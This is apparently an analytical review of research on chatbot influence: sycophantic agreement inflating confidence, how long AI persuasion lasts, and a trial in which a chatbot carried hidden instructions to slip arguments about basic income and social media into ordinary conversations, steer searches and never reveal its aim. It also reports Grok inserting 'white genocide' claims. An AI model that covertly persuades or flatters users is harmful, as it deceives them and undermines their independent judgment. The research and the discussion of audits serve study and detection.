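The ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as the versions designed to agree with them. It may have offered sequences like 8-10-12 only because they are the obvious continuation of 2-4-6, rather than from any tendency to please, but the effect on the user is the same. A fair sample of the evidence helped people, while contradiction did not clearly help more than confirmation.

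A chatbot can select political arguments in the same way, although political opinions have no hidden rule to discover. If someone who rates a basic income at 70 hears five more arguments for it, she may move to 76, or stay at 70 and feel surer of her view. Either way, she still supports a basic income but would now be harder to persuade against it.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. As Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare with a chatbot told either to validate their view or to question it, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The validating chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones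 made them less so. People who talked with a validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

To separate the effect of facts from that of flattery, the third experiment had some chatbots give one-sided facts and others only praise or disagree. The facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, as Batista and Griffiths' model would predict. A polite, restrained chatbot could therefore harden opinions just as well as a flattering one.

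### Why people rate agreeable chatbots highly

The flattery did affect how much people enjoyed the conversation. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people also rated the quality of the flattering replies about 9% higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

Part of the reason seems to be that people judge balance relative to their own views. Rathje and colleagues' participants considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased. The writers who shared their assistant's slant were also the least likely to notice it. But when asked directly in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), users rated the more sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic, by 2.32 SD. People can apparently notice that a chatbot is agreeable and still consider its advice fair. This may be because the models rarely said outright that a user was right and instead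 used neutral, academic language, as Stanford's account notes.

The preference for flattery also has limits. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with one told to be even more sycophantic, and people found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. Cheng's and Rathje's teams had instead compared flattery with criticism. People may like about as much agreement as chatbots already give them, and dislike getting either more or less.

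*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices between replies, the kind of data that developers use to train models. People chose the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the agreement was often deserved. But when users made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own questions. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, people chose the less agreeable reply to such claims more often, by 2.3 points. People may therefore favor undeserved agreement most in the kind of conversation that Cheng and colleagues studied, though this depends on who is choosing and what they are asked to judge.

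### Does ordinary advice push people further?

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best test of whether a typical sycophantic chatbot polarizes people, because they included a group with no chatbot. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made their choice either after chatting with an AI or without doing so.

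The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 SD closer together than similar people without a chatbot. The more sycophantic version removed most of this effect but did not clearly push people further apart than having no chatbot. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the AI to drive choices apart.

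Choices seem to have converged because the chatbot gave people information. They converged more when it gave more facts, and people who used it were more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more, though they may also differ from less frequent users in other ways.

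*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* gives stronger reason to doubt that chatbots can harden views at all. In that experiment, 1,968 people discussed a political issue such as housing or immigration with GPT-4, which was instructed either to strengthen or to weaken their view, while a control group discussed a non-political topic. The conversations made people less confident in their views, but there was no sign that they could make people more confident. The drop in confidence was still detectable up to 21 days later. None of the other experiments on slant or sycophancy described here measured anything after the session. Williams-Ceci and colleagues contacted people weeks apart, but the earlier contact only recorded their starting opinions.

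*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) also reports that people were less certain of most of their false political beliefs after conversations with GPT-4o, and that 29% switched to a more accurate belief.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' experiments sometimes changed attitudes when told to flatter or challenge people, but had no effect when unprompted. The critical chatbot could have produced the whole difference that Cheng and colleagues found, so their results are compatible with a chatbot that only weakens views. The findings still differ in that newer models told to validate people made them more certain, while GPT-4 told to strengthen their views did not.

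One likely reason is that people with firm opinions have little room to become firmer. Someone who is 85% sure can gain at most 15 points but can lose 85, and she has probably already heard most of the arguments on her own side. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, where everyone began unsure about a conspiracy theory, chatbots raised belief about as easily as they lowered it. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that opposing arguments carried more weight than supporting ones, which counts against the idea that familiar arguments are weaker, but people would not have rehearsed a position on most of their tasks. The GPT-4 experiment could also have missed a small effect. If people were divided evenly, each group had about 650 members, and the margin of error was roughly 0.11 SD before any adjustment for their earlier answers.

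In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked with chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. The researchers' reading of the conversations suggests that people with moderate views were more open to persuasion, while some with extreme views held firmly to them when the chatbot disagreed.

Flattery may do the most harm in personal conflicts. A chatbot that helps a user with an investment can draw on information she doesn't have, and even a slanted selection of it can correct her. When she describes a quarrel with her sister, the chatbot has only her account to go on. If it doesn't prompt her for her sister's side, she may leave with the view she brought and what seems to be an independent opinion supporting it.

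## Follow-up surveys: how much of the change remains

Most of the effects described so far were measured minutes after the conversation ended. In five studies, the same people answered questions again weeks or months later.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 774 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then rebutted that evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked with it about something harmless, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group, and this difference was almost the same ten days and two months later.

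Changes in political attitudes lasted less well. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recontacted people who had talked with GPT-4o about British policies. After one month, 36% of the effect of people's first conversation remained, as did 42% of the effect of their second.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the US, Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. The group that heard arguments for one candidate and the group that heard arguments for the other ended up about 10 points further apart in Canada and Poland, and about 3 points further apart in the US. The researchers recontacted only the Americans, among whom the effect had been smallest.

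In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Sheen (2025) had GPT-3.5 argue to American participants that people should be free to buy and sell kidneys, then asked the participants for their views again after 1, 7 and 18 weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up. In September 2026, they again surveyed the participants in their contests between AI and human persuaders.

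| Topic | Model | Delay | Effect straight after | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | GPT-4 Turbo | 2 months | 16.8 | No clear change | About 100% |
| British policies (2025) | GPT-4o | 1 month | About 9 | 3 to 4 | 36–42% |
| Trump or Harris | Several AI agents with web search | 6 weeks | About 3 | About 0.8 | 26% or 34% |
| Sale of kidneys | GPT-3.5 | 18 weeks | About 0.6 (9-point scale) | About 0.4 | About 60% |
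| British policies (2026) | Six newer models | 5–10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 15% |

Effects are in scale points, except the one for kidney sales. The election figures compare people who heard one side with people who heard the other, because that trial had no neutral control group.

### How certain are these shares?

The share of an effect that remains at follow-up is especially uncertain when the immediate effect is small. Suppose two trials each measure effects to within 1.5 points. In trial A, the effect falls from 15 points to 6, so the estimated share remaining is 40%. The later effect could be anywhere from 4.5 to 7.5 points, so the share could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. In trial B, the effect falls from 3 points to 1.2, which also leaves 40%, but the later effect could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 2.7 points, so the share could be anywhere from zero to 90%. Both ranges would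 be wider if they included the uncertainty in the immediate effect.

The US election trial is like trial B. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote. Straight after the conversation, people who had heard the case for Harris were 3.06 percentage points more likely to choose her than people who had heard the case for Trump, and those who had heard the case for Trump were 2.22 points more likely to choose him. At the follow-up, these differences were 2.97 and 0.04 points. Taken at face value, 97% of the effect on choosing Harris remained and 2% of the effect on choosing Trump, though both were measured in the same people after the same conversations. Chance explains this gap better than anything about the candidates does.

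To get a steadier figure, the researchers tested whether the people who moved most during the conversation were also furthest from their starting point six weeks later. They fitted this equation, measuring both changes from the answer each person gave before the conversation:

later change = a + b × immediate change + c × first answer

The value of b would be 1 if everyone kept all of their movement and 0 if nobody kept any. The estimate was 0.34, with a plausible range of 0.23 to 0.44. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, cites this figure as "one-third" as evidence against the suspicion that the original shifts were volatile. In the researchers' simulations, estimating b detected a lasting effect in 85% of cases, while comparing the groups at follow-up detected one in 41%.

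b reflects any lasting change, whatever caused it, and some apparent changes are just careless answers. Suppose a voter's true preference is always 60. She clicks 56 before the conversation, 60 after it and 60 again six weeks later. She seems to have moved by 4 points and kept all 4, although nothing changed her mind. Including the first answer in the equation barely helps. If nobody's preference changed and every answer contained a small random error of the same size, b would still be just under 0.5. The simulations could not have revealed this problem because the first two simulated answers differed only by the effect of the conversation.

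Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis is correlational, but argue that outside influences are unlikely to matter much because only about eight minutes separated the first two answers. This addresses concerns about news events, but not random error. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids the problem, and by that measure 26% of the change remained, which was indistinguishable from zero. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that the change in candidate preference lasted.

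Sheen's results need similar care. According to the thesis abstract, only arguments that told a story still worked after seven weeks. The table shows how far each group had moved from its starting point, in standard deviations of individual change.

| Type of argument | Straight after | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to society | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Rights and duties | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
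| Emotion | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Story | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

At seven weeks, the figures for stories (0.22) and benefits to society (0.19) were practically the same, though the first narrowly reached statistical significance and the second narrowly missed it. Eleven weeks later, the figure for benefits to society was the larger of the two. A direct comparison found no evidence at either time that the groups had changed by different amounts.

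Combining the four types gives a better estimate. At 18 weeks, treated participants were 0.32 points more favourable than at the start, while the control group, who had written a paragraph about their own view, were 0.04 points less favourable. The difference of 0.36 has a margin of error of about 0.5, so anywhere from none to all of the original effect could remain. Sheen counts the effect as durable because the treated group had changed significantly and the control group had not. But the two groups no longer differed clearly at 7 or 18 weeks. In a second experiment, which used GPT-4o and added free trade as a topic, the difference was already unclear after one week.

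The two studies with large immediate effects give firmer estimates. In the two months after the conversation, average belief in the conspiracy theories changed by an estimated 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3. In the 2026 follow-up, an estimated 1.9 points of the effect remained, with a range of 0.4 to 3.3, or roughly 3% to 26% of the original effect. So the difference between the two results is real and needs an explanation.

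### Why some changes last longer

Part of the difference is due to the delay, which was ten months rather than two. But after one month, the British policy effects had already shrunk by more than half, while the change in conspiracy beliefs was intact.

One likely reason is that a conspiracy theory is a claim about facts, while an attitude towards a policy depends on weighing many considerations. Someone who thinks NASA faked the Moon landing because the flag seems to wave may learn that a rod along the top held it out. She no longer has that reason to believe the theory, even if she forgets where she learned about the rod. On a policy question, a chatbot can bring dozens of arguments for one side to mind, but people may return to their old views as they forget those arguments.

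Costello and colleagues offer a related explanation. Psychologists expect changes of mind to last longer when they come from thinking carefully about arguments than when they come from superficial cues, such as an attractive speaker. The chatbot mostly gave people evidence and alternative explanations, so the researchers suggest that participants had thought the matter through.

This theory fits other results less well. Sheen expected conversation to produce lasting change because it makes people think actively, but the effects became hard to detect within weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 15% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders'. They had thought the AI's effect would fade faster, because its long, fast messages might leave people less time to examine the arguments. The human figure could plausibly be anything from zero to about 25%, so the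 comparison doesn't show that AI persuasion lasts longer either. According to Hölbling and colleagues, studies of persuasion by language models almost never measure the mental processes involved, so there is little direct evidence of what kind of thinking people did.

The conspiracy experiment differed in other ways. Participants chose a theory they already believed and supplied their own evidence, which the chatbot could answer point by point. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the chatbot as true, while chatbots in the political experiments were often less accurate. Any of these differences could have made the change last. An experiment that tracked the effects of both a factual correction and a policy argument over time, using the same model and the same kind of participants, would help to separate these explanations.

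The effects may also fade because people hear counterarguments. In the US election trial, 26% or 34% of the effect remained after six weeks, depending on the method. This is close to the 36% to 42% that remained after a month in the British study, which was not tied to an election. The US effects would be expected to fade quickly, because both campaigns were trying to win over the same voters during the trial. The American figure is uncertain, so the comparison can't rule out that the campaign mattered, but it shows no sign of a large difference.

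Lin and colleagues tested the idea more directly by asking people how closely they had followed news about the candidates. They estimated that the share of the change that remained was 30 percentage points lower for someone who followed the news as closely as possible than for someone who ignored it completely. But the true difference could be anywhere from 100 points lower to 10 points higher, so this test can hardly distinguish a huge effect of the news from none. A campaign may do more to limit the immediate effect, since people who have heard about Trump for years have less to learn from a chatbot.

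The shares of the change that remained also depend on who returned for the follow-up. They are too high if the people who dropped out kept less of the change than those who returned. The conspiracy study lost 14% of its participants by the follow-up, the US election trial lost 16%, the 2026 follow-up lost about 31%, and Sheen's first experiment lost 45% by week 18.

One cautious approach is to assume that everyone who dropped out returned to their original view. On that assumption, the effect on conspiracy beliefs was still 12.7 points, about three-quarters of its original size. Lin and colleagues' estimate fell from 0.34 to 0.25, and the 2026 figure would fall from 15% to about 10%. So dropout may have made all these changes look somewhat more durable than they were, but it can't explain why the conspiracy result lasted so much better than the others.

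### What two measurements can't show

Most of these studies measure the effect once right after the conversation and once later, so they can show that it shrank but not how it shrank over time. The table shows three ways an effect could fall from 10 points to 4 over one month.

| How the effect fades | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses the same number of points each month | 4 | 0 | 0 |
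| Loses the same proportion each month | 4 | 1.6 | 0.001 |
| Falls quickly, then stays the same | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A one-month follow-up can't distinguish these patterns. If the effect falls quickly and then levels off, a chatbot that persuades someone in January could still affect her vote in November. With either of the other patterns, it would need to persuade her again close to the election.

Comparing the British studies suggests that the decay slows. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months and about 0.01% after ten. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 15% remained, and even the bottom of their plausible range, 3%, is well above both figures. But the two studies used different models and issues, so effects in the 2026 study may have faded more slowly from the start. Neither study shows whether the remaining 1.9 points will last or are still shrinking.

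More follow-ups help only if each one is precise. Sheen measured attitudes three times after the first day. The average change seems to have fallen quickly and then levelled off, but the margins of error are also consistent with it having disappeared. Costello and colleagues' two follow-ups are more informative, since belief stayed level from the end of the conversation to ten days and then to two months, though it could have declined later.

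### Do people just repeat their earlier answers?

Someone who answered 70 after talking with a chatbot might answer 70 again a month later because she remembers that answer and wants to be consistent. A control group doesn't solve this problem, because its members may also repeat their earlier answers, which no chatbot had changed. The difference between the groups would then persist even if the persuasion had worn off.

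All five studies asked people for a rating straight after the conversation, so people may have just repeated that rating at the follow-up. Researchers could test this by having a randomly chosen half of the participants skip that rating and answer only at the follow-up. If people were repeating their earlier answers, the later effect would be smaller in that half.

Repetition can't be the main influence on later answers, because if people were just repeating their earlier answers, the British policy effects would not have shrunk by more than half in a month. Repetition could still explain some of the remaining effect, especially when only a few points remained.

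The evidence is stronger for the conspiracy beliefs, because Costello and colleagues also asked about 15 well-known theories besides the one each person had discussed. For theories that people had believed at the start, belief fell by about 6 points more in the treated group than in the control group, and the gap was still 5.3 points two months later. People could have produced this result by repeating their earlier answers only if they remembered roughly where they had put the slider for several theories they had not discussed.

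Two of the studies tested whether people remembered the conversation. In the US election trial, those who could recall anything about it seemed to keep more of their change, but the difference could be due to chance. Sheen found that people who reported a more vivid memory had moved slightly further towards the chatbot's position after a week (correlation 0.12), while how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference (−0.01). The vividness result is hard to interpret, since being persuaded might make a conversation more memorable. Both studies also tested memory of the conversation, but the objection is about people remembering their own answers.

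### A lasting answer or a lasting preference?

Even a genuine, lasting change in someone's rating may not change what they choose. A *Nature* referee raised this point in the published peer review file for the election study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. A supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has barely changed their view, so the referee asked how many people had switched sides. Another referee objected that the study had not measured real behaviour, such as turnout or donations.

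The paper's voting questions come closer to measuring a preference, since people had to name a choice. But these are the same results that suggested almost all of the effect lasted for Harris and almost none for Trump, so they can't settle how much of a change in preference lasts. People also said only how they would vote if the election were held that day.

Among these studies, only Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up involved a real choice. About four and a half months after their fundraising experiment, they gave participants a new chance to donate. Neither the AI nor the professional canvassers detectably affected these later donations. The AI's lead over the canvassers had shrunk from 14.7% of the available money to 1.4%, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 5%. So at least two-thirds of the AI's advantage had probably disappeared.

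The chatbot may have persuaded people to give once without making them care more about the charity. It may also have made them care more, but some felt they had already done their part. The control group in the original experiment had only 341 people, so the follow-up could also have missed a small lasting effect. Still, this result does not support the idea that a single conversation creates a lasting preference for giving.

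Some of the people in the 2026 follow-up had talked with a persuader only five months earlier, but half had done so around ten months earlier or more. This is the longest delay tested for persuasion by conversational AI. There is no evidence about what remains after a year, or whether a second conversation on the same subject would restore the lost effect or make it last longer.

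## Trials over weeks of ordinary use

The follow-up surveys measured how long the effects of one or two arranged conversations lasted. People who use a chatbot every day may have hundreds of conversations with it. They may come to trust it, and it can repeat an argument many times, so its influence could build up. But most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with politics, so it has few chances to make political arguments.

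A company could try to create more chances for its chatbot to persuade users. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and sinus treatments. In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues tested the effect of a subtler attempt over eight weeks.

### How the covert trial worked

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, so that they could control its hidden instructions. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another chatbot could transfer a summary of their preferences, which made the new one feel more familiar. For the first four weeks, everyone did paid tasks with it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Average trust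 in the service rose slightly during those weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

Velez and colleagues then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

- **Covert (1,422 people):** for eight weeks, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's existing view on a universal basic income.
- **Control (1,106 people):** the chatbot had no such instructions.
- **Overt (632 people):** the chatbot had no such instructions either, but in the final survey these people had one conversation with a bot that openly argued against their view.

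The payment during these weeks was $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, on any subject.

The covert instructions told the chatbot to mention a basic income "in passing" and add one or two sentences for its side, but only in conversations that already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if a natural opening came up. A second model checked the results and deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

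The researchers chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy case. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians from both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it relates to everyday worries about money. AI companies also have some stake in it. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

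### How often the argument reached people

Velez and colleagues expected almost everyone in the covert group to come across the subject of a basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on its home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention a basic income at least once. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks.

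The average person in the covert group had about 65 conversations. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in 2.2 of them and argued its assigned side in only 1.2. When assigned to oppose the policy, it raised the subject less often than when assigned to support it, and it often acknowledged the benefits before expressing any doubt.

It would have had even fewer openings on most other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. The war in Iran came up in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

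### A tenfold difference

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes, in SDs | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Effect on a yes-or-no version of the question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median words about a basic income, per conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect is hard to distinguish from zero, with a plausible range from just below zero to 0.069 standard deviations. On the yes-or-no measure, the range runs from 1.6 points opposite the intended direction to 3.7 points in the intended direction. Velez and colleagues compare the covert effect with the effect of campaign adverts on how much people like a candidate, which is also small.

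Rarity is the obvious explanation, since a chatbot can't persuade people who never hear its argument. The trial makes it possible to check how much this explains. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. (Among everyone in the covert group, including those who skipped the survey, 44% heard it.) If the other half of the group was unaffected, then the half that heard the argument must account for the whole average effect:

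0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

People who chat about wages and benefits differ from people who don't, so comparing only those who heard the argument with the control group could bias the estimate. Random assignment makes only the whole groups comparable. The division avoids this bias if the instructions changed attitudes only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. If merely mentioning the policy also persuaded people, 0.07 is too high.

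The covert chatbot reached only half as many people as the overt one, and it moved those it reached only about a fifth as far. Together, these account for the tenfold difference in average effect. If the only difference had been the number of people reached, those who heard the covert argument would have moved by 0.36 SD, like those in the overt group, and the covert group's average would have been about 0.18. The weaker effect on people who heard the argument matters more and is harder to explain.

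Before the trial, the researchers had ruled out the possibility that the models were poor at arguing about this policy. In an experiment with 1,000 people on the survey site Prolific, one conversation moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the service's default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, the alternative.

Length is a better explanation, since a covert conversation contained about a quarter as many words on the subject as an overt one. But people who saw a basic income mentioned at all saw it in nearly four conversations on average. That comes to roughly 200 words over eight weeks, about as many as in one overt conversation, so the total amount can't be the whole reason either. Four brief mentions in conversations about other things may have less effect than one exchange in which a person raises objections and gets answers.

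Some of the effect had probably also faded before it was measured. The overt group answered the survey straight after their conversation, while people in the covert group might have last heard the argument weeks before. In the 24 hours before the survey, about a quarter of respondents had had a conversation where the subject could come up. Among them, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD after the same correction for people the argument didn't reach, which is two-fifths of the overt effect rather than a fifth. This is only suggestive, because the researchers looked at this group after seeing the results, and people weren't randomly assigned to have such a conversation recently. But it fits the evidence that persuasion by chatbots fades quickly.

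The overt figure may also be too high, because politeness towards the bot could have raised it but is unlikely to have raised the covert one. De Quidt and colleagues put the average limit on demand effects at 0.13 SD. Subtracting all of that would leave an overt effect of 0.23 SD, still three times the covert effect among people it reached.

### Does covert persuasion build up?

Velez and colleagues asked all participants about a basic income in seven weekly surveys and never found a clear difference between the covert group and the others. The estimated differences ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with no upward trend to support the fear that small nudges accumulate in everyday use.

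This is weaker evidence against a build-up than it seems, because the weekly surveys could have detected a large effect growing over time but not a small one. During the first five weeks, at most a third of the covert group had heard anything. If each of those people had moved by 0.07 SD, the group average would have moved by about 0.02 SD, roughly the size of the random error in each survey.

The researchers also tested whether people who heard more arguments moved further. They replayed people's conversations from before the trial with the covert instructions switched on, and counted how often the chatbot raised the subject. They used this count instead of the actual number of persuasive conversations because people who talk a lot about money may change their views for other reasons. The count predicted later exposure fairly well. The third of people with the highest counts later had 1.87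 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but they were no more persuaded.

Here too, a small relationship could have gone undetected. The covert group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved by 0.034 SD, or about 0.03 SD per conversation if each had the same effect. The top third would then have moved about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, which is well within the margin of error. The result does rule out that each covert conversation worked as well as an overt one, since the top third would then have moved about 0.4 SD more than the bottom third.

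### When people have to discuss the subject

In a smaller experiment during the four weeks of paid tasks, Velez and colleagues tested what covert persuasion can do when it is not rare. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out the harms unless the user raised them, steer web searches towards favourable research, and never reveal its aim. For the other half, it had instructions to give a balanced account.

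The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, about five times the effect in the eight-week trial on basic income. The comparison isn't exact, because the topics differ and the social media control group heard a balanced account rather than nothing. But covert persuasion worked fairly well when the user was already talking about the subject and the chatbot could make a full case, so it evidently isn't weak in itself.

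After this experiment, the researchers removed the instructions and kept asking participants about social media. This produced one of the most detailed records of how the effects of chatbot persuasion fade.

| Weeks after the first survey | Effect (SD) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 36% |
| 6 | 0.07 | 39% |
| 7 | 0.08 | 48% |
| 8 | 0.06 | 35% |
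| 9 | 0.03 | 16% |

Each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.08 SD, so the small rises and falls mean little, and by the ninth week the effect can't be distinguished from zero. The numbers fit both an effect that drops quickly and then levels off and one that shrinks by about 18% every week, which would also leave 0.03 SD after nine weeks. The effect starts out so small that even seven surveys of more than 2,000 people can't tell the two patterns apart.

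The results for individual questions are more suggestive. Agreement that social media does more good than harm rose by only 0.07 SD and soon returned to about its starting level. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful fell by 0.19 SD and was still about 0.10 SD lower eight weeks later. This fits the idea that changed beliefs about facts outlast changed attitudes, which was one explanation for the durable fall in conspiracy beliefs. But the effect on the belief question was also larger to begin with, and the researchers had not preregistered any of these analyses.

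No such record exists for basic income. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the trial, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. We therefore don't know how long that effect lasts, or how much of the 0.36 SD effect from the overt conversation lasted.

### What users noticed

Few people would keep using an assistant that lectures them, so trying to persuade users could lose a company some of them. After eight weeks, people in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the service was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it, by 0.11 SD each. In standard deviations, these effects were about three times as large as the effect of the instructions on people's attitudes.

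It is less certain whether this would drive away a real company's customers. The covert group trusted the service as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But participants were earning money for their conversations, so a mildly annoyed user had good reason to stay.

Arguing openly would have been far more noticeable. People rated the overt bot 1.55 SD higher for trying to persuade them than the control group rated a bot that chatted about autumn. The researchers also took 437 real opening messages that the covert chatbot had answered by mentioning a basic income, and generated a new reply to each under the overt instructions. They scored both sets with a reward model, a program trained to predict which replies people will like, and the covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher. Overt replies that didn't mention a basic income scored about the same as the covert ones, so most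 of the gap came from the persuasion itself.

Velez and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to persuade people both effectively and without detection by changing only a chatbot's instructions. They add that outsiders could catch a company trying it, because covert arguments have to appear in the chatbot's replies, and auditors can send the same questions every month and look for changes. Such an audit would need careful design, because the covert instructions in this trial pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, and an auditor who averaged replies across many accounts might have seen no slant.

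### How far the result carries

The trial's design made persuasion easier than it would usually be. The researchers chose a subject that comes up often and on which people don't hold firm views, paid participants to keep talking, and added features that brought up the economy. If the subject had been abortion or a presidential election, the chatbot would have had fewer chances to raise it, and people's opinions would have been firmer.

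Other features limited how persuasive the trial's chatbot could be. A company could let its chatbot raise the subject more often or argue for longer. It could also train the model to be more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, instead of just instructing it to be, or feed it slanted sources, as the social media experiment did in a small way. The company's users might have known the product for years rather than four weeks. Unlike the trial's participants, they would not have signed a consent form saying that they might encounter persuasive information.

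The trial gives only weak evidence that trust is the most important of these. The covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted the service beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The result also depends on what the company wants to influence. Political persuasion is hard to slip into ordinary use because people rarely talk to chatbots about politics. But a person who asks which book to buy has already raised the subject, and Salvi and colleagues' chatbot influenced that choice even when it hid its purpose. The basic income trial is good evidence that a few quiet asides don't change political attitudes much, but we can't infer much from it about the effect of advice that people ask for.

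The paper doesn't treat even the political effect as harmless, because a shift of this size could matter in a close election. It could if the effect is real and carries over to votes, but the change measured by the study's yes-or-no question was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Returning to the same subject every week

Velez and colleagues exposed their covert group to a little persuasion at a time, while other researchers have brought people back for repeated, full-length conversations. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 3,080 conversations in which 770 Italian adults each talked to one of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each person had four conversations a week apart, always with the same model and on the same topic, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation.

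Participants began each session by writing at least 50 words setting out their view, then exchanged ten messages with the model. The models, which had no position to defend, were instructed to point out fallacies in the person's arguments, keep replies to about 100 words and not let the person change the subject. Participants saw suggested phrases for challenging the model. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

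Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed these ratings in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* and found that conviction hardly changed. People who started out highly convinced mostly stayed that way, and the typical rating changed by about 10 points from one week to the next. Reports of changed opinions varied more. They were higher among people who trusted language models more, and this trust was the best predictor the researchers had.

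The title overstates the evidence. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so we can't tell what the conversations changed. The researchers also asked about conviction only after each conversation, so the baseline already includes any effect of the first one, which may well have been the largest. The models criticised arguments rather than promoting a view, so they weren't pushing people in any particular direction. Someone who believes that humans are warming the climate can accept that one of her arguments is faulty and remain just as convinced of her view.

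The link with trust is also hard to interpret. People who trust chatbots may be more willing to say that a conversation changed their minds, whether or not it did. One sample record in the dataset shows how far reported change can diverge from actual change. The participant rated their conviction in their initial arguments at 100, the maximum, and the change in their opinion at 50. Carrillo and colleagues partly accept this point and suggest reading the opinion-change rating as a sense of having been influenced.

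Dropout limits the study further. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four sessions, and the researchers kept 770 of them. People who quit partway through a month of conversations with an AI probably trust it less than people who finish.

In Talk2AI, most people were about as sure of their arguments after four weekly conversations with a critical chatbot as they were after the first. This is evidence against the effect building up dramatically over repeated conversations, but it doesn't show what four conversations with a persuasive chatbot would do.

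### Does familiarity make people more receptive?

Repeated conversations might also work indirectly, by making people more willing to take a chatbot's advice on anything. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days talking with a language model about their relationships, including setting boundaries and repairing strained friendships. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that was given no information about them, summaries of their earlier conversations, or a profile based on a long questionnaire.

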